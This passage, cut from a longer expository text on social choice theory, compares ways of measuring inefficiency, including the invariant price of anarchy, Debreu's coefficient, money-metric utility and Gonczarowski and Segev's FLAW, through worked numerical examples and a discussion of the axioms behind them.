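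*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) illustrates the effect of the units with a game. Ann and Bob each decide whether to contribute to a joint project. The payoffs below reproduce the paper's ratios and are measured from a baseline in which both get nothing.

| Who contributes | Ann | Bob | Sum | Product | Sum if Ann's payoffs triple | Product if Ann's payoffs triple |
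|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 27 |
| Only Ann | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Only Bob | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 13 | 12 |
| Neither | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Each person gains by not contributing, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is the last row. The highest sum of payoffs is 6 and the equilibrium sum is 4, a ratio of 3/2. Tripling Ann's payoffs doesn't change the equilibrium, but the sum is now highest when only Bob contributes, and the ratio becomes 13/8. The ratio of the highest product of payoffs to the equilibrium product is 9/4 in both cases.

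The figure of 9/4 still depends on the choice of function. In the paper's general definition, the exponents add up to 1, so for two equally weighted people we take the square root of the product. The ratio is then 3/2, which is just as invariant as 9/4.

When the exponents add up to 1, the paper proves a bound for games in which each player picks one resource and gets less from it as more players use it. The bound limits the ratio of the highest possible welfare to the welfare reached when no player gains by switching. Suppose two farmers choose between a well that yields 2 units of water and one that yields 1, and share the water equally if they choose the same well. If both use the larger well, each gets 1 unit, and neither gains by moving. If they use different wells, they get 2 and 1. Welfare, the square root of the product of their amounts, is 1 in the first case and about 1.41 in the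 second, so the ratio is about 1.41. The bound for games of this kind is 2. If payoffs can fall as fast as 1/n^p, where n is the number of users, the bound is 2^p.

The proof compares each player's equilibrium payoff with the payoff from moving alone to the resource that player uses in the optimum. In the worst case, that resource would then hold both its equilibrium users and its optimal users. Averaged over the players, this at most doubles the optimal number of users, which divides the payoff by at most 2 to the power p. The bound also covers the long-run results of certain learning processes, in which players adjust their choices over many rounds.

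#### What the invariance leaves to judgement

The reservation cost has the same effect as a distant reference outcome. If drivers would put up with 30 minutes on the two roads, selfish driving saves them 29 minutes and the optimum saves them 29.25, so selfish driving looks less than 1 percent worse. The equilibrium itself cannot be the reference, although it is a natural status quo, because every driver's gain at equilibrium would then be zero and the ratio would have no finite value.

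Somebody must also decide how far people's costs are comparable. If the costs have a common unit, the planner may add up the savings, multiply them or use the smallest one. Shilov and colleagues calculated an inefficiency ratio for each of these three measures, with a lower ratio meaning less inefficiency. They did this for two travellers on a small network, with and without a toll on the congested road.

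| Measure | Ratio without a toll | Ratio with a toll of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of savings | 1.055 | 1.086 |
| Product of savings | 1.134 | 1.057 |
| Smallest saving | 1.143 | 1.143 |

The toll is harmful when judged by the sum, helpful when judged by the product, and makes no difference when judged by the smallest saving. The sum and the smallest saving also gave different results in a simulation of 14,178 trips in Zurich. Raising the toll from 0.0002 to 0.0006 francs per kilometre made traffic considerably more efficient as measured by the sum, but no toll in the tested range did better than having none as measured by the smallest saving. The 2026 paper therefore concedes that one cannot fully understand the loss from uncoordinated behaviour without comparing utilities between people. Besides vNM preferences, the invariant ratio needs a baseline or reservation cost for each person, and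 its value depends on that baseline and on the function of the gains.

### Measuring waste in goods

When people share divisible goods, the goods can serve as the unit of measurement. Debreu (1951), in *The Coefficient of Resource Utilization*, used them to measure the "dead loss" of an economy that has not reached its Pareto frontier. The coefficient is the smallest fraction of society's resources that could keep everyone as well off as they are now.

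Suppose there are 10 apples and 10 pears. Ann cares only about apples and has 6 apples and 2 pears, while Bob cares only about pears and has 4 apples and 8 pears. They could be as well off with 6 apples and 8 pears in all. We can shrink both stocks in proportion to 8 of each before Bob becomes worse off, so the coefficient is 0.8 and the group is wasting a fifth of its resources. Counting pears in kilograms would not change the coefficient.

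*Who's afraid of aggregating money metrics?* (Bosmans, Decancq and Ooghe, 2018) explains that other economists measured the same waste differently. Maurice Allais had measured how much of one chosen good society could give up, which in this example is 40 percent of the apples or 20 percent of the pears. John Hicks and Marcel Boiteux valued the waste at reference prices. At $1 for each piece of fruit, the stock is worth $20 and the necessary fruit $14, so the waste is $6. If apples cost $2 and pears still cost $1, the waste is $10. The result depends on how one measures the distance between what society has and what it needs, even though the facts about Ann and Bob are the same.

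Debreu's coefficient requires only people's preferences over bundles and the total quantities of goods, without lotteries or comparisons between people. It has a fixed upper limit of 1, and one can compare the fractions of resources wasted in two economies. But it applies only when we can shrink the available resources, so it cannot be used to choose between five bridges. It also cannot settle conflicts of interest, because all efficient distributions get a coefficient of 1, including those that give Ann nearly everything. A, B and C all lie on the Pareto frontier, so a measure of this kind would not distinguish them.

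### Money-metric utility

Money-metric utility, which goes back to Lionel McKenzie in 1957 and Paul Samuelson in 1974, is the smallest income that would make someone as well off as they are now if they could buy goods at given reference prices. It represents the person's preferences over bundles and is measured in dollars for everybody, so we can add the amounts up if we are willing to count a dollar at these prices equally for all.

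The ranking depends on the reference prices. In one distribution, Ann has 6 apples and Bob has 8 pears. In another, Ann has 9 apples and Bob has 4 pears. If each piece of fruit costs $1, the totals are $14 and $13, so the first distribution ranks higher. If apples cost $2 and pears still cost $1, the totals are $20 and $22, so the second ranks higher.

Reference prices must come from outside the current market. Chambers and Hayashi (2008) point out in *Money metric utilitarianism* that if current prices are the reference and the starting distribution is efficient, a move to any other efficient distribution with different prices will always appear to be a loss, so the method would never recommend it. Choosing reference prices is an ethical decision. Chambers and Hayashi cite David Donaldson's observation that high reference prices for luxury goods give more weight to the wealthy.

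Chambers and Hayashi propose averaging the total of people's money-metric utilities over many possible price lists, weighted by probabilities. This is the only method that satisfies a handful of axioms, the most important of which limits what a planner may know. The planner may know the total quantities of goods and which totals would be enough to keep everybody as well off, but not who has what. A planner with only this information cannot take equality into account. They stress that money-metric utilities only represent the resulting ranking and have no meaning of their own as comparisons between people. The axioms also leave the choice of probabilities open, so they determine neither a single ranking nor a measure of how much better one outcome is than another.

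#### Transfers that lose money on the way

Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson showed in 1988 that money metrics can count against transfers from rich to poor. Suppose Ann and Bob have the same preferences over rice and tea. They want only rice until they have 4 units, and after that each unit of rice is useful only with a unit of tea. Ann has 1 unit of rice, and Bob has 10 of rice and 6 of tea. If rice and tea each cost $1 per unit, Ann's money-metric utility is $1 and Bob's is $16.

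Bob now gives Ann 3 units of rice and 2 of tea. Ann has 4 units of rice and some tea that she has no use for, so her utility rises to $4. Bob has 7 units of rice and can use only 3 of his 4 units of tea, so his falls to $10. Ann has gained $3 and Bob has lost $6, so society approves only if it gives Ann's dollars at least twice the weight of Bob's. With other preferences, Bob's loss can be arbitrarily large relative to Ann's gain.

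Blackorby and Donaldson concluded that welfare analysis with money metrics is flawed. Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet concluded instead that one should use money metrics but give absolute priority to the worst-off person, so that a transfer to that person is an improvement however much is lost along the way. Bosmans and colleagues reject an assumption both sides share, that every transfer from richer to poorer is an improvement. In the example, nothing was wasted before the transfer, but 3 units of tea are of no use to anybody after it. The transfer reduces inequality but also efficiency, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is worthwhile.

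They therefore require society to approve only transfers that leave efficiency unchanged. Suppose Ann has 5 units of rice and 1 of tea, and Bob has 11 and 7. Transferring 2 units of each from Bob to Ann wastes nothing. Ann's money-metric utility rises from $6 to $10 and Bob's falls from $18 to $14. The total stays the same, as it does for every transfer of this kind, so there is no leak.

Bosmans and colleagues combine this requirement with anonymity, continuity and two further axioms. One is that giving somebody more of every good and nobody less is an improvement. The other is that society measures everybody's situation with the same family of nested, numbered sets of bundles, where a person's number is that of the largest set containing nothing they prefer to what they have. The axioms imply that each set contains the bundles one can afford with a given budget at fixed prices, so society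 must use money metrics. It must also combine them in a way that never ranks a more equal division of the same total as worse. The theorem concerns a ranking and does not settle the reference prices or the degree of concern for equality. Bosmans and colleagues suggest relying in practice only on comparisons that hold for a whole range of prices.

### Opportunity sets and the poverty line

The axioms in *A Fairness Justification of Utilitarianism* (Piacquadio 2017) allow sets of other shapes. The working-paper version (Piacquadio 2016) starts with a puzzle about two analysts who study the same people with the same formula. Person A's utility is consumption to the power 2/3 times leisure to the power 1/3, and B's has the exponents swapped. The analysts agree on everyone's preferences but recommend different policies because one enters consumption in dollars and the other in thousands of dollars.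 Switching from thousands of dollars to dollars multiplies A's utility by 100 and B's by 10, so A counts ten times as much relative to B as before.

To avoid such accidents, Piacquadio has society choose a family of opportunity sets, each larger than the last. Two people are equally well off if, for some set in the family, each is as satisfied with what they have as they would be with their favourite bundle from that set. The sets could be budgets at fixed prices, which gives money metrics again. Or each set could contain all the bundles that have no more of any good than some multiple of a reference bundle.

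Three fairness axioms limit how society may use these comparisons. A large enough gain for one person can make up for another's loss. Nobody counts as more deserving than anyone else. Society must favor a transfer of goods from a better-off person to a worse-off one with the same preferences. Together with weak Pareto (society prefers a change that makes everybody better off), continuity, and separability (people whose bundles don't change cannot affect the ranking), these axioms require society to rank outcomes by the sum of an index of each person's well-being.

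The index requires preferences over bundles but not over lotteries. Its curvature comes partly from the transfer axiom and partly from society's aversion to inequality, not from individuals' attitudes to risk. The indices are cardinal, but their sum represents only a ranking, and its zero can be moved. Society must also choose the opportunity sets, which determine how much each good counts.

Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber returned to vNM utilities in 2021 for people who face risks to their income. They scale each person's utility so that everyone has the same utility at the poverty line and gains the same amount there from one more dollar. If people dislike risk, an extra dollar then adds more utility below the line than above it, so a small transfer from someone above the line to someone below always raises the sum of utilities.

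Scaling utilities from 0 to 1 does not guarantee this. Suppose incomes run from $0 to $100, and that Ann doesn't mind risk while Bob's utility is proportional to the square root of his income. On this scale, a dollar is worth 0.01 to Ann at any income but only about 0.008 to Bob at an income of $40. Taking a dollar from Ann at $60 and giving it to Bob at $40 therefore lowers the sum. If utilities are instead scaled so that a dollar is worth 1 to each person at a poverty line of $50, the dollar is worth 1 to Ann and about 1.12 to Bob, so the transfer raises the sum.

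The method also counts a more risk-averse person as worse off than a less risk-averse person with the same income, except at the poverty line. If utility at the line is 0, Ann's utility is 50 at an income of $100 and −50 at $0, while Bob, who is more risk-averse, has about 41 and −100. Anyone who thinks that disliking risk doesn't make a person with a secure income worse off will find this hard to accept.

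Fleurbaey and Zuber's sum has a fixed zero and a fixed unit, a dollar at the poverty line, so it gives a number and can be used for different populations. It needs extra information, namely everyone's income and the poverty line. If the line were $30 instead of $50, the dollar would be worth only 0.87 to Bob, and the transfer from Ann would again be a mistake.

In 2014, Fleurbaey and Koichi Tadenuma published a theory whose main aim is to compare different populations. Piacquadio's criterion depends on the preferences of the people in a given society, so it may change if others join. Fleurbaey and Tadenuma look for a single ordering of all situations, where a situation is a population of any size, its members' preferences and the goods each member has. One could use this ordering to compare two countries, or the same country in two years.

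According to Piacquadio, such a universal ordering requires a weaker commitment to equality. It has to favour a transfer from a richer to a poorer person only when the two share homothetic preferences, which means that multiplying two bundles by the same factor never changes which one they prefer. The preferences over rice and tea are not homothetic, so society might even favour a transfer from Ann to Bob. The theory also needs goods in measurable quantities and a standard for comparing one person's bundle with another's. With these, one could judge that Ann and Bob's town is better off than its neighbour, but not by how much.

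## Which axioms fix a single number?

Fleurbaey and Tadenuma asked which of two societies is better off. Gonczarowski and Segev instead ask how far each group falls short of what it could have achieved. On their approach, a poor town that makes the best of its options has a loss of zero, while a rich town that chooses badly has a positive loss. They want to derive the size of this loss from preferences over lotteries, without using goods, prices or an externally supplied reference outcome.

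The goal is to find a social inefficiency function, I. For any context K and any lottery x over its alternatives, it gives a number I(K, x) that is zero or positive, with higher numbers meaning worse outcomes. The alternatives can be any finite set, such as five bridges or all the ways to assign houses to families. The same function covers every context, so an axiom can link the numbers in one context to those in another.

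### The six axioms

One of the axioms refers to two imaginary outcomes. The ideal point gives each person the utility of their best alternative, which is 10 for Ann and 40 for Bob when they choose between A, B and C. The point of minimal expectations gives each person the utility of their worst lottery on the Pareto frontier, which is 0 for Ann (at B) and 20 for Bob (at A). No lottery over A, B and C reaches either point. Both points come from bargaining theory, where Roth (1977) used them as reference points in *Independence of irrelevant alternatives, and solutions to Nash's bargaining problem*.

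| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Pareto monotonicity | If everyone finds x at least as good as y, then I(K, x) ≤ I(K, y). If someone also strictly prefers x, then I(K, x) < I(K, y). |
| Anonymity | If K′ differs from K only in which person has which preferences, then I(K′, x) = I(K, x). |
| Expected inefficiency | If z gives x with probability α and y otherwise, then I(K, z) = α·I(K, x) + (1 − α)·I(K, y). |
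| Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) | Suppose K′ is K with some alternatives removed, and both contexts have the same ideal point and the same point of minimal expectations. Then I(K′, x) − I(K′, y) = I(K, x) − I(K, y) for all lotteries x and y over the remaining alternatives. |
| Population-size stability | If K* consists of several separate copies of K, then I(K*, (x, …, x)) − I(K*, (y, …, y)) = I(K, x) − I(K, y). |
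| Feasibility | In every context K, some lottery x has I(K, x) = 0. |

Under Pareto monotonicity, C is less inefficient than an even chance of A or B, because C is better for Ann (6 versus 5) and just as good for Bob. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the axiom applies in both directions, so both lotteries get the same number.

Anonymity means that only the preferences in the group matter, not who has them. If Ann and Bob exchanged preferences, A, B and C would keep their numbers. The axiom alone does not determine how many of Bob's points one of Ann's is worth, because it applies to whole lists of preferences, not to comparisons between one person's gain and another's.

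The expected inefficiency axiom makes society neutral towards risk. It sets the loss from a procedure that involves chance, such as drawing lots for houses, equal to the average of the losses from its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Judging such procedures is one of the main uses that Gonczarowski and Segev have in mind. Combined with Pareto monotonicity, the axiom leads to a weighted sum of utilities, by the reasoning behind Harsanyi's theorem.

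IIA is motivated by the idea that the gap between two outcomes should not change merely because other options are added or removed. But some options do matter, because they determine how much each person has at stake. The axiom therefore allows the gap to change only if removing options alters the best somebody could get or the worst somebody could get on the frontier.

Population-size stability concerns groups of different sizes. Suppose two people in another town have the same preferences as Ann and Bob and face the same choice. We can treat the two towns as one context with four people. Its alternatives are pairs such as (A, C), which means A in the first town and C in the second, and nobody cares what the other town chooses. Choosing A instead of C in both towns affects twice as many people as in one town, but the axiom requires the difference in inefficiency to stay the same. The number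 must therefore behave like an average per person. The ratio for selfish driving also behaves this way, because if drivers spend 4/3 of the optimal time in each of two identical cities, they also spend 4/3 of it in both cities combined. Anyone who thinks two wasteful towns lose twice as much as one can multiply the number by the population.

The feasibility axiom fixes the zero by requiring that some lottery in each context has no loss. It doesn't specify which lottery, because we don't know in advance which alternative is best. The axiom rules out measuring losses from the ideal point, because Ann and Bob cannot both have their favourites, and even C would then have a positive loss.

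### Calculating FLAW

Gonczarowski and Segev construct a function that satisfies all six axioms and call it FLAW, for Frontier-normalized Loss in Average Welfare. To calculate it, take any vNM utility function uᵢ for each of the n people. Let maxᵢ and minᵢ be the highest and lowest values of uᵢ on the Pareto frontier. The average welfare of a lottery x is

V(K, x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ (uᵢ(x) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

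and its inefficiency is the shortfall from the highest average in the context:

FLAW(K, x) = max V(K, ·) − V(K, x).

The search for the maximum can be limited to the sure alternatives, because no lottery has a higher average than its best prize. The original zero and unit of each person's utility cancel out of the fraction.

On the frontier, Ann's utilities run from 0 to 10 and Bob's from 20 to 40. The table includes D, the alternative worth −10 to Ann and 20 to Bob:

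| Alternative | Ann, rescaled | Bob, rescaled | Average | FLAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0 |
| D | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.05 |

The first three numbers are the same whether or not D is available. D lies off the frontier, so it doesn't affect Ann's scale, and her utility for it is below 0. Relative utilitarianism set Ann's zero at D, which halved the weight of each of her points and put B ahead of C.

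The table also determines the FLAW of lotteries. An even chance of C or D has a FLAW of 0.525, and an even chance of A or B has 0.05. E, the redundant alternative worth 5 to Ann and 30 to Bob, also has a FLAW of 0.05, because both find it exactly as good as the even chance of A or B.

A and B have a small but positive loss although both lie on the frontier. In a move from A to C, Ann loses 0.4 of her range and Bob gains 0.5 of his, a net gain of 0.1, or an average of 0.05 per person. FLAW therefore ranks outcomes even when people's interests conflict, and not only when everybody would agree to a change. No frontier outcome can have a FLAW above 1, since all the rescaled utilities there lie between 0 and 1. Off the frontier there is no upper limit, and if D were worth −1,000 to Ann, its FLAW would be 50.55.

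The alternatives can also be the outcomes of a game. In the joint project discussed earlier, Ann and Bob each get 3 if both contribute and 2 if neither does. If only one contributes, that person gets 1 and the other gets 4. The frontier runs from 1 to 4 for each person, so the rescaled average is 2/3 if both contribute, 1/2 if one does and 1/3 if neither does. The equilibrium, in which nobody contributes, has a FLAW of 1/3. If Ann's payoffs triple, the ratio of the highest total payoff to the equilibrium total changes from 3/2 to 13/8, but the FLAW of the equilibrium is still 1/3. Unlike the invariant price of anarchy, the FLAW doesn't require anyone to specify a baseline.

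### What the theorem establishes

The main result of Gonczarowski and Segev, their Theorem 1, is that a social inefficiency function I satisfies the six axioms if and only if there is a constant c, positive and finite, such that

I(K, x) = c · FLAW(K, x)

for every context K and every lottery x over its alternatives. The theorem adds that the statement fails if one drops any of the axioms, which they show with a counterexample for each.

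The constant only sets the unit, like the choice between metres and feet. It must be the same in every context, so anyone who doubles the numbers in one town must double them everywhere. Adding a constant is not allowed, because the best outcome would then have a positive loss. Loss is therefore on a ratio scale, and D's loss is 21 times A's under every function that satisfies the axioms. The theorem also covers the example of Ann and Bob, two people with three alternatives, which the usual form of Dhillon and Mertens's theorem does not. Harsanyi's theorem left the weights open, and the theorems about relative utilitarianism determined only a ranking.

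#### People with nothing at stake on the frontier

The theorem covers only contexts in which everyone prefers some options on the frontier to others. If Carol is indifferent between A, B and C and likes only D less, her highest and lowest utilities on the frontier are equal, so the formula divides by zero.

Such people need not be rare. When a town assigns houses, somebody may have a favourite that everyone else ranks last. Every efficient assignment gives this person that house, because otherwise they and its occupant would both gain by swapping. The condition also excludes every context with only one person, because the frontier then contains only that person's favourite outcomes, and they are indifferent between those. More importantly, it excludes groups whose members all agree on what is best. If every resident's favourite is the same bridge, the frontier contains nothing else, and the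 theorem gives no number for the loss from building a different bridge.

The first version of the paper, from December 2024, covered these cases by allowing infinite losses. In that version, someone like Carol adds nothing to the loss from an outcome that is as good for her as the frontier, but any outcome that is worse for her has an infinite loss. If Ann alone chooses C over A, her loss is infinite, however slight her preference. Building a bridge that every resident finds slightly worse than their shared favourite also has an infinite loss.

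Gonczarowski and Segev prove that the axioms themselves force this. Suppose Carol's utility is 0 for A, B and C and −1 for D, and let D′ be an alternative that is the same as D for Ann and Bob but worth −2 to Carol. Carol's preferences are the same whether D or D′ is the only alternative available alongside A, B and C, because with only two utility levels, −1 and −2 both mean just that the alternative is worse than the other three. The two contexts differ only in the name of the fourth alternative, so D and D′ must have the same loss. Both are dominated, and adding a dominated alternative doesn't change the other alternatives' losses, so D and D′ must still have the same loss when both are available. But D is better than D′ for Carol and just as good for Ann and Bob, so Pareto monotonicity requires D to have a smaller loss. No finite losses can satisfy both requirements.

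The general treatment needed an exception to the Pareto axiom for outcomes whose losses are both infinite, and a seventh axiom, independence of irrelevant preferences. When two separate groups form one context and only the first changes its choice, this axiom requires that the resulting difference in inefficiency not depend on the second group's preferences. Without it, the unit could depend on how many people have something at stake on the frontier. For instance, contexts with three such people might use one unit, and contexts with two such people and Carol might use another. If everyone in every context has something at stake, the unit cannot vary in this way and the axiom is unnecessary. The current version therefore has simpler axioms but does not cover the groups that agree.

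### Which alternatives are irrelevant?

Arrow, Nash and Gonczarowski and Segev all use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for different requirements. Removing one alternative at a time from A, B, C and D shows what the last of these permits:

| Available | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Without D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | – |
| Without C | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
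| Without B | 0 | – | 0 | 2.5 |

Removing C leaves both reference points unchanged. Ann's best outcome is still worth 10 and Bob's 40, and their worst frontier outcomes are still worth 0 and 20. The axiom therefore requires the gaps between the remaining outcomes to stay the same, so D is still exactly 1 worse than A. But every number falls by 0.05, because the group can no longer do better than A or B.

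Removing B changes both points, lowering Bob's best from 40 to 30 and raising Ann's worst outcome on the frontier from 0 to 6. The axiom then imposes nothing, and C, which ranked above A when B was available, now ties with it. Arrow's pairwise condition forbids this, since nobody's preference between A and C has changed. Under Peitler and Schlag's distinction, FLAW departs from Arrow by violating menu independence, because removing B changes how society ranks the remaining alternatives. FLAW still never uses preferences over alternatives outside the context.

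The new axiom is stricter than Arrow's in one respect, because it preserves differences as well as order. If every loss were divided by the number of available alternatives, removing C would not change the order of A, B and D, but it would widen the gap between A and D from 1/4 to 1/3, which the axiom prohibits.

Nash's axiom, as Roth and Malouf state it in *Shared information in bargaining*, requires that if two bargainers should choose an outcome from a larger set, they should also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it and has the same disagreement point. Suppose that Ann and Bob get R if they fail to agree, and that R is worth −10 to Ann and 0 to Bob. Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains over R, which selects C from the lotteries over A, B and C. If B becomes unavailable, the axiom requires them to choose C again, even though the most Bob could hope for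 has fallen by a quarter. FLAW has no R to fix the scales, so removing B changes them and leaves A and C equally good.

*Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) notes that critics have long objected to Nash's axiom. Roth studied what happens when the axiom applies only if certain points stay the same. If only the disagreement point must stay the same, the axiom leads to Nash's solution. If the ideal point must stay the same as well, it leads to a solution that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. Roth also characterized the solutions that result when only the ideal point, or only the point of minimal expectations, must stay the same.

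He did not consider requiring both of these points to stay the same, as Gonczarowski and Segev do. Their axiom is weaker than one that uses either point alone, because fewer pairs of contexts meet the condition. But with two points for each person, a context has enough information to fix both a zero and a unit, so no outside reference is necessary.

### Why dominated alternatives do not matter

Adding D left the numbers for A, B and C unchanged, and the axioms guarantee this for any dominated alternative. Gonczarowski and Segev call this property invariance to dominated alternatives. It follows in three steps from Pareto monotonicity, IIA and feasibility.

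Both reference points depend only on the frontier, which doesn't change when D is removed. IIA then implies that the differences between the numbers for A, B and C, or for lotteries over them, are the same with or without D. Removing D can therefore only shift all the numbers by the same constant.

Feasibility and Pareto monotonicity exclude such a shift. When D is available, some lottery has a loss of zero. If that lottery gives D any probability, we can replace D in it with something at least as good for everyone, and the loss cannot rise. So some lottery over A, B and C alone has a loss of zero, and no other lottery has a lower loss. When D is absent, some lottery over A, B and C must also have a loss of zero. The lowest loss among lotteries over A, B and C is therefore zero in both contexts. Since the differences between these lotteries' losses are also the same in both contexts, each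 lottery has the same loss in both.

The property makes the measure easier to use. To compare five plausible bridges with FLAW, an analyst needs to know people's preferences only over those bridges and the frontier, not over every possible terrible bridge. The methods of Kaneko and Nakamura and of Dhillon and Mertens, by contrast, both rely on worst outcomes. Gonczarowski and Segev argue that the frontier is the right set of alternatives to consult because it consists of exactly those outcomes that could be socially best for some choice of utility functions.

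Arrow's example against relative utilitarianism shows both the appeal and the drawback of the property. Two people have utilities of 1 for x, 0.9 for y and 0 for z, and a third has 0.5 for x, 1 for y and 0 for z. Scaling everyone from 0 to 1 over all three alternatives gives totals of 2.5 for x and 2.8 for y, so y wins. Without z, rescaling gives the first two people 1 for x and 0 for y, and the third 0 for x and 1 for y, so x wins by 2 to 1. Arrow thought that deleting z, everyone's worst alternative, should make no difference. FLAW meets this requirement, with a loss of 0 for x and 1/3 for y whether or not z is available. Its loss for z is 7.

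Yet z provides the only evidence of how much these people care about the choice between x and y. The first two would accept at most a 10 percent risk of z to get x instead of y, while the third would accept a 50 percent risk to get y instead of x. If z is a fair basis for comparison, the third person cares more, which is a reason to choose y. FLAW does not use this evidence and, with only two alternatives on the frontier, selects x because the majority prefers it. Pearce's kindergarten example relied on the same kind of evidence, but about infeasible alternatives.

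For readers who want z to count, Gonczarowski and Segev offer a version that replaces the point of minimal expectations in IIA with the worst point, which gives each person the utility of their worst alternative, even if that alternative is dominated. With the other axioms unchanged, this determines a different number, again up to a single constant across all contexts. It ranks alternatives as relative utilitarianism does. If we scale Ann's and Bob's utilities from 0 to 1 over A, B, C and D and measure the average shortfall from the best alternative, B has a loss of 0, C 0.10, A 0.25 and D 0.75. FLAW gives C 0, A and B 0.05, and D 1.05.

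The second measure avoids some of FLAW's gaps because a group that agrees on its favourite alternative still has a worst one to set the scale. But anyone can change its results by proposing a terrible alternative. Each set of axioms leads to one number, and the two numbers differ on which alternative is best. A measure is therefore unique only relative to the axioms one accepts. Gonczarowski and Segev acknowledge this and do not claim that their axioms are the only possible ones or the best.

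### Is it the first such number?

As far as Gonczarowski and Segev know, nobody had previously derived from axioms a measure of social welfare that applies to any set of alternatives, depends only on vNM preferences, can be compared across contexts, and has a numerical value that is unique up to the choice of unit, with no freedom to add a constant.

Formulas with these features were always easy to write down. Computer scientists often assume that each person's utilities add up to 1, or run from 0 to 1, and then report how close a procedure comes to the highest total. One can also take the totals in relative utilitarianism, subtract each from the highest, and divide by the number of people, but the theorems about relative utilitarianism don't single out the resulting number. The claim to priority is about the argument for the formula, and it would be wrong without the words "from axioms".

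The claim would also be wrong without the phrase "arbitrary sets of alternatives", because Debreu's coefficient already gave economies a comparable number without utility functions. That coefficient works only where there are goods to measure, and it treats all efficient outcomes as equally good.

*When Do Markets Work?* (2026) explains this equal treatment of efficient outcomes by relating the coefficient to a planner's welfare loss. In its model, a planner gives each consumer a weight, and the loss is the gap between the market outcome and the planner's best outcome. The lowest loss over all weights equals −ln of Debreu's coefficient. For other weights, within certain limits, the loss is larger by an amount that measures how far they are from the most favourable ones. Debreu's coefficient therefore rates an outcome using the weights most favourable to it. Ann and Bob's choice of A would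 have no loss by this standard, since some weights rank A first. FLAW uses weights that are set before the outcome is considered, so A has a positive loss.

The idea of finding a reference point inside each set of options is older too. *Reference functions and possibility theorems for cardinal social choice problems* (Conley, McLean and Wilkie, 1996) shows that three sets of bargaining axioms each lead to an impossibility when applied to social choice. It then introduces a reference function, which selects for each set a point from which to measure people's gains. The impossibilities disappear when some of the axioms are applied only to sets with the same reference point. Gonczarowski and Segev restrict IIA in much the same way, though they do not cite this paper. *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* (Vartiainen, 2007) also has no disagreement outcome. Its axioms select a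 solution and a reference point that together maximise the Nash product.

Nalebuff (2019) comes close to FLAW's formula in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*. He looks for a solution that is the same whether the bargainers think of gains over disagreement or sacrifices relative to the ideal point. He sets each side's disagreement point to 0 and largest possible gain to 1, and one version of his axioms then selects the outcome with the highest sum. With R as the disagreement point, the sums for A, B and C are 1.5, 1.5 and 1.55, so C wins again. But his zero, like Nash's, comes from outside the set of options.

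These three theories determine which alternative to choose but do not assign a loss to the rejected ones, so they are not counterexamples to the claim. The works that do assign numbers need something besides preferences over lotteries, such as quantities of goods or, in Fleurbaey and Zuber's case, incomes and a poverty line. None of these rivals therefore refutes the claim, but its novelty is the combination of properties, most of which earlier authors had achieved separately.

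Gonczarowski and Segev also wrote in their first version that they knew of no earlier paper that used even FLAW's ranking. The closest is the rule that Peitler and Schlag derived for normalizing over the menu. It ranks alternatives as FLAW does whenever no alternative on the menu is worse for anyone than their worst outcome on the frontier, as with A, B and C. When D is added to the menu, Peitler and Schlag's rule selects B, while FLAW still selects C.

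## Why do the six axioms leave only one function?

Checking that FLAW satisfies the six axioms is easy. The harder part of Theorem 1 is proving that only FLAW and its multiples do. Gonczarowski and Segev start with any function that satisfies the axioms and show how each axiom narrows the forms it can take, until only the choice of unit remains.

### Weights within one context

Three of the axioms, Pareto monotonicity, expected inefficiency and feasibility, determine the form of the function within a single context. The first two make the loss affine in people's utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. For any utility functions u₁, …, uₙ that represent the preferences, there are numbers a and c₁, …, cₙ such that

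I(K, x) = a − [c₁u₁(x) + … + cₙuₙ(x)].

The loss should fall when someone becomes better off, so we would expect the weights to be positive. This takes some work to prove, because a context may offer no way to help one person without harming another. Suppose that Ann and Bob can choose only between A, worth 10 to Ann and 20 to Bob, and B, worth 0 to Ann and 40 to Bob, and that both alternatives have a loss of zero. Weights of 2 for Ann and 1 for Bob fit these numbers if a is 40, since both weighted totals are 40. Weights of −2 and −1 also fit if a is −40, even though they would make the loss rise when someone became better off.

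Gonczarowski and Segev therefore prove that positive weights always fit as well. They consider every change in utilities that the context allows and that helps somebody without harming anybody. Pareto monotonicity requires each such change to lower the loss, so the loss falls by at least some fixed amount for each unit of utility gained. Farkas's lemma, a standard theorem about systems of linear inequalities, then implies that we can replace any negative or zero weights with positive ones without changing any loss.

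De Meyer and Mongin (1995) had already proved a more general result of this kind in *A note on affine aggregation*. Besides Pareto indifference and strong Pareto, they cover an intermediate condition, that society must rank one outcome at least as high as another whenever everyone does. Under this condition, the weights can be chosen so that none is negative.

Their note also explains why the axiom needs its weak part, which applies when everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another. Suppose Ann's and Bob's preferences are exactly opposed, so that helping one always harms the other. The strict part, which applies when someone gains and nobody loses, then has no effect, so on its own it would allow society's ranking to follow some third quantity that neither of them cares about. The weak part prevents this by requiring equal losses whenever both people are indifferent.

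Feasibility then determines a. No loss is negative and some lottery has a loss of zero, so a must equal the highest weighted total in the context. The loss from an outcome is therefore the highest total minus that outcome's total.

So far, each context can have its own weights. If each of Ann's points counts for 3 and each of Bob's for 1, the totals for A, B and C are 50, 40 and 48, and the losses are 0, 10 and 2. These numbers satisfy all three axioms.

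### The canonical context

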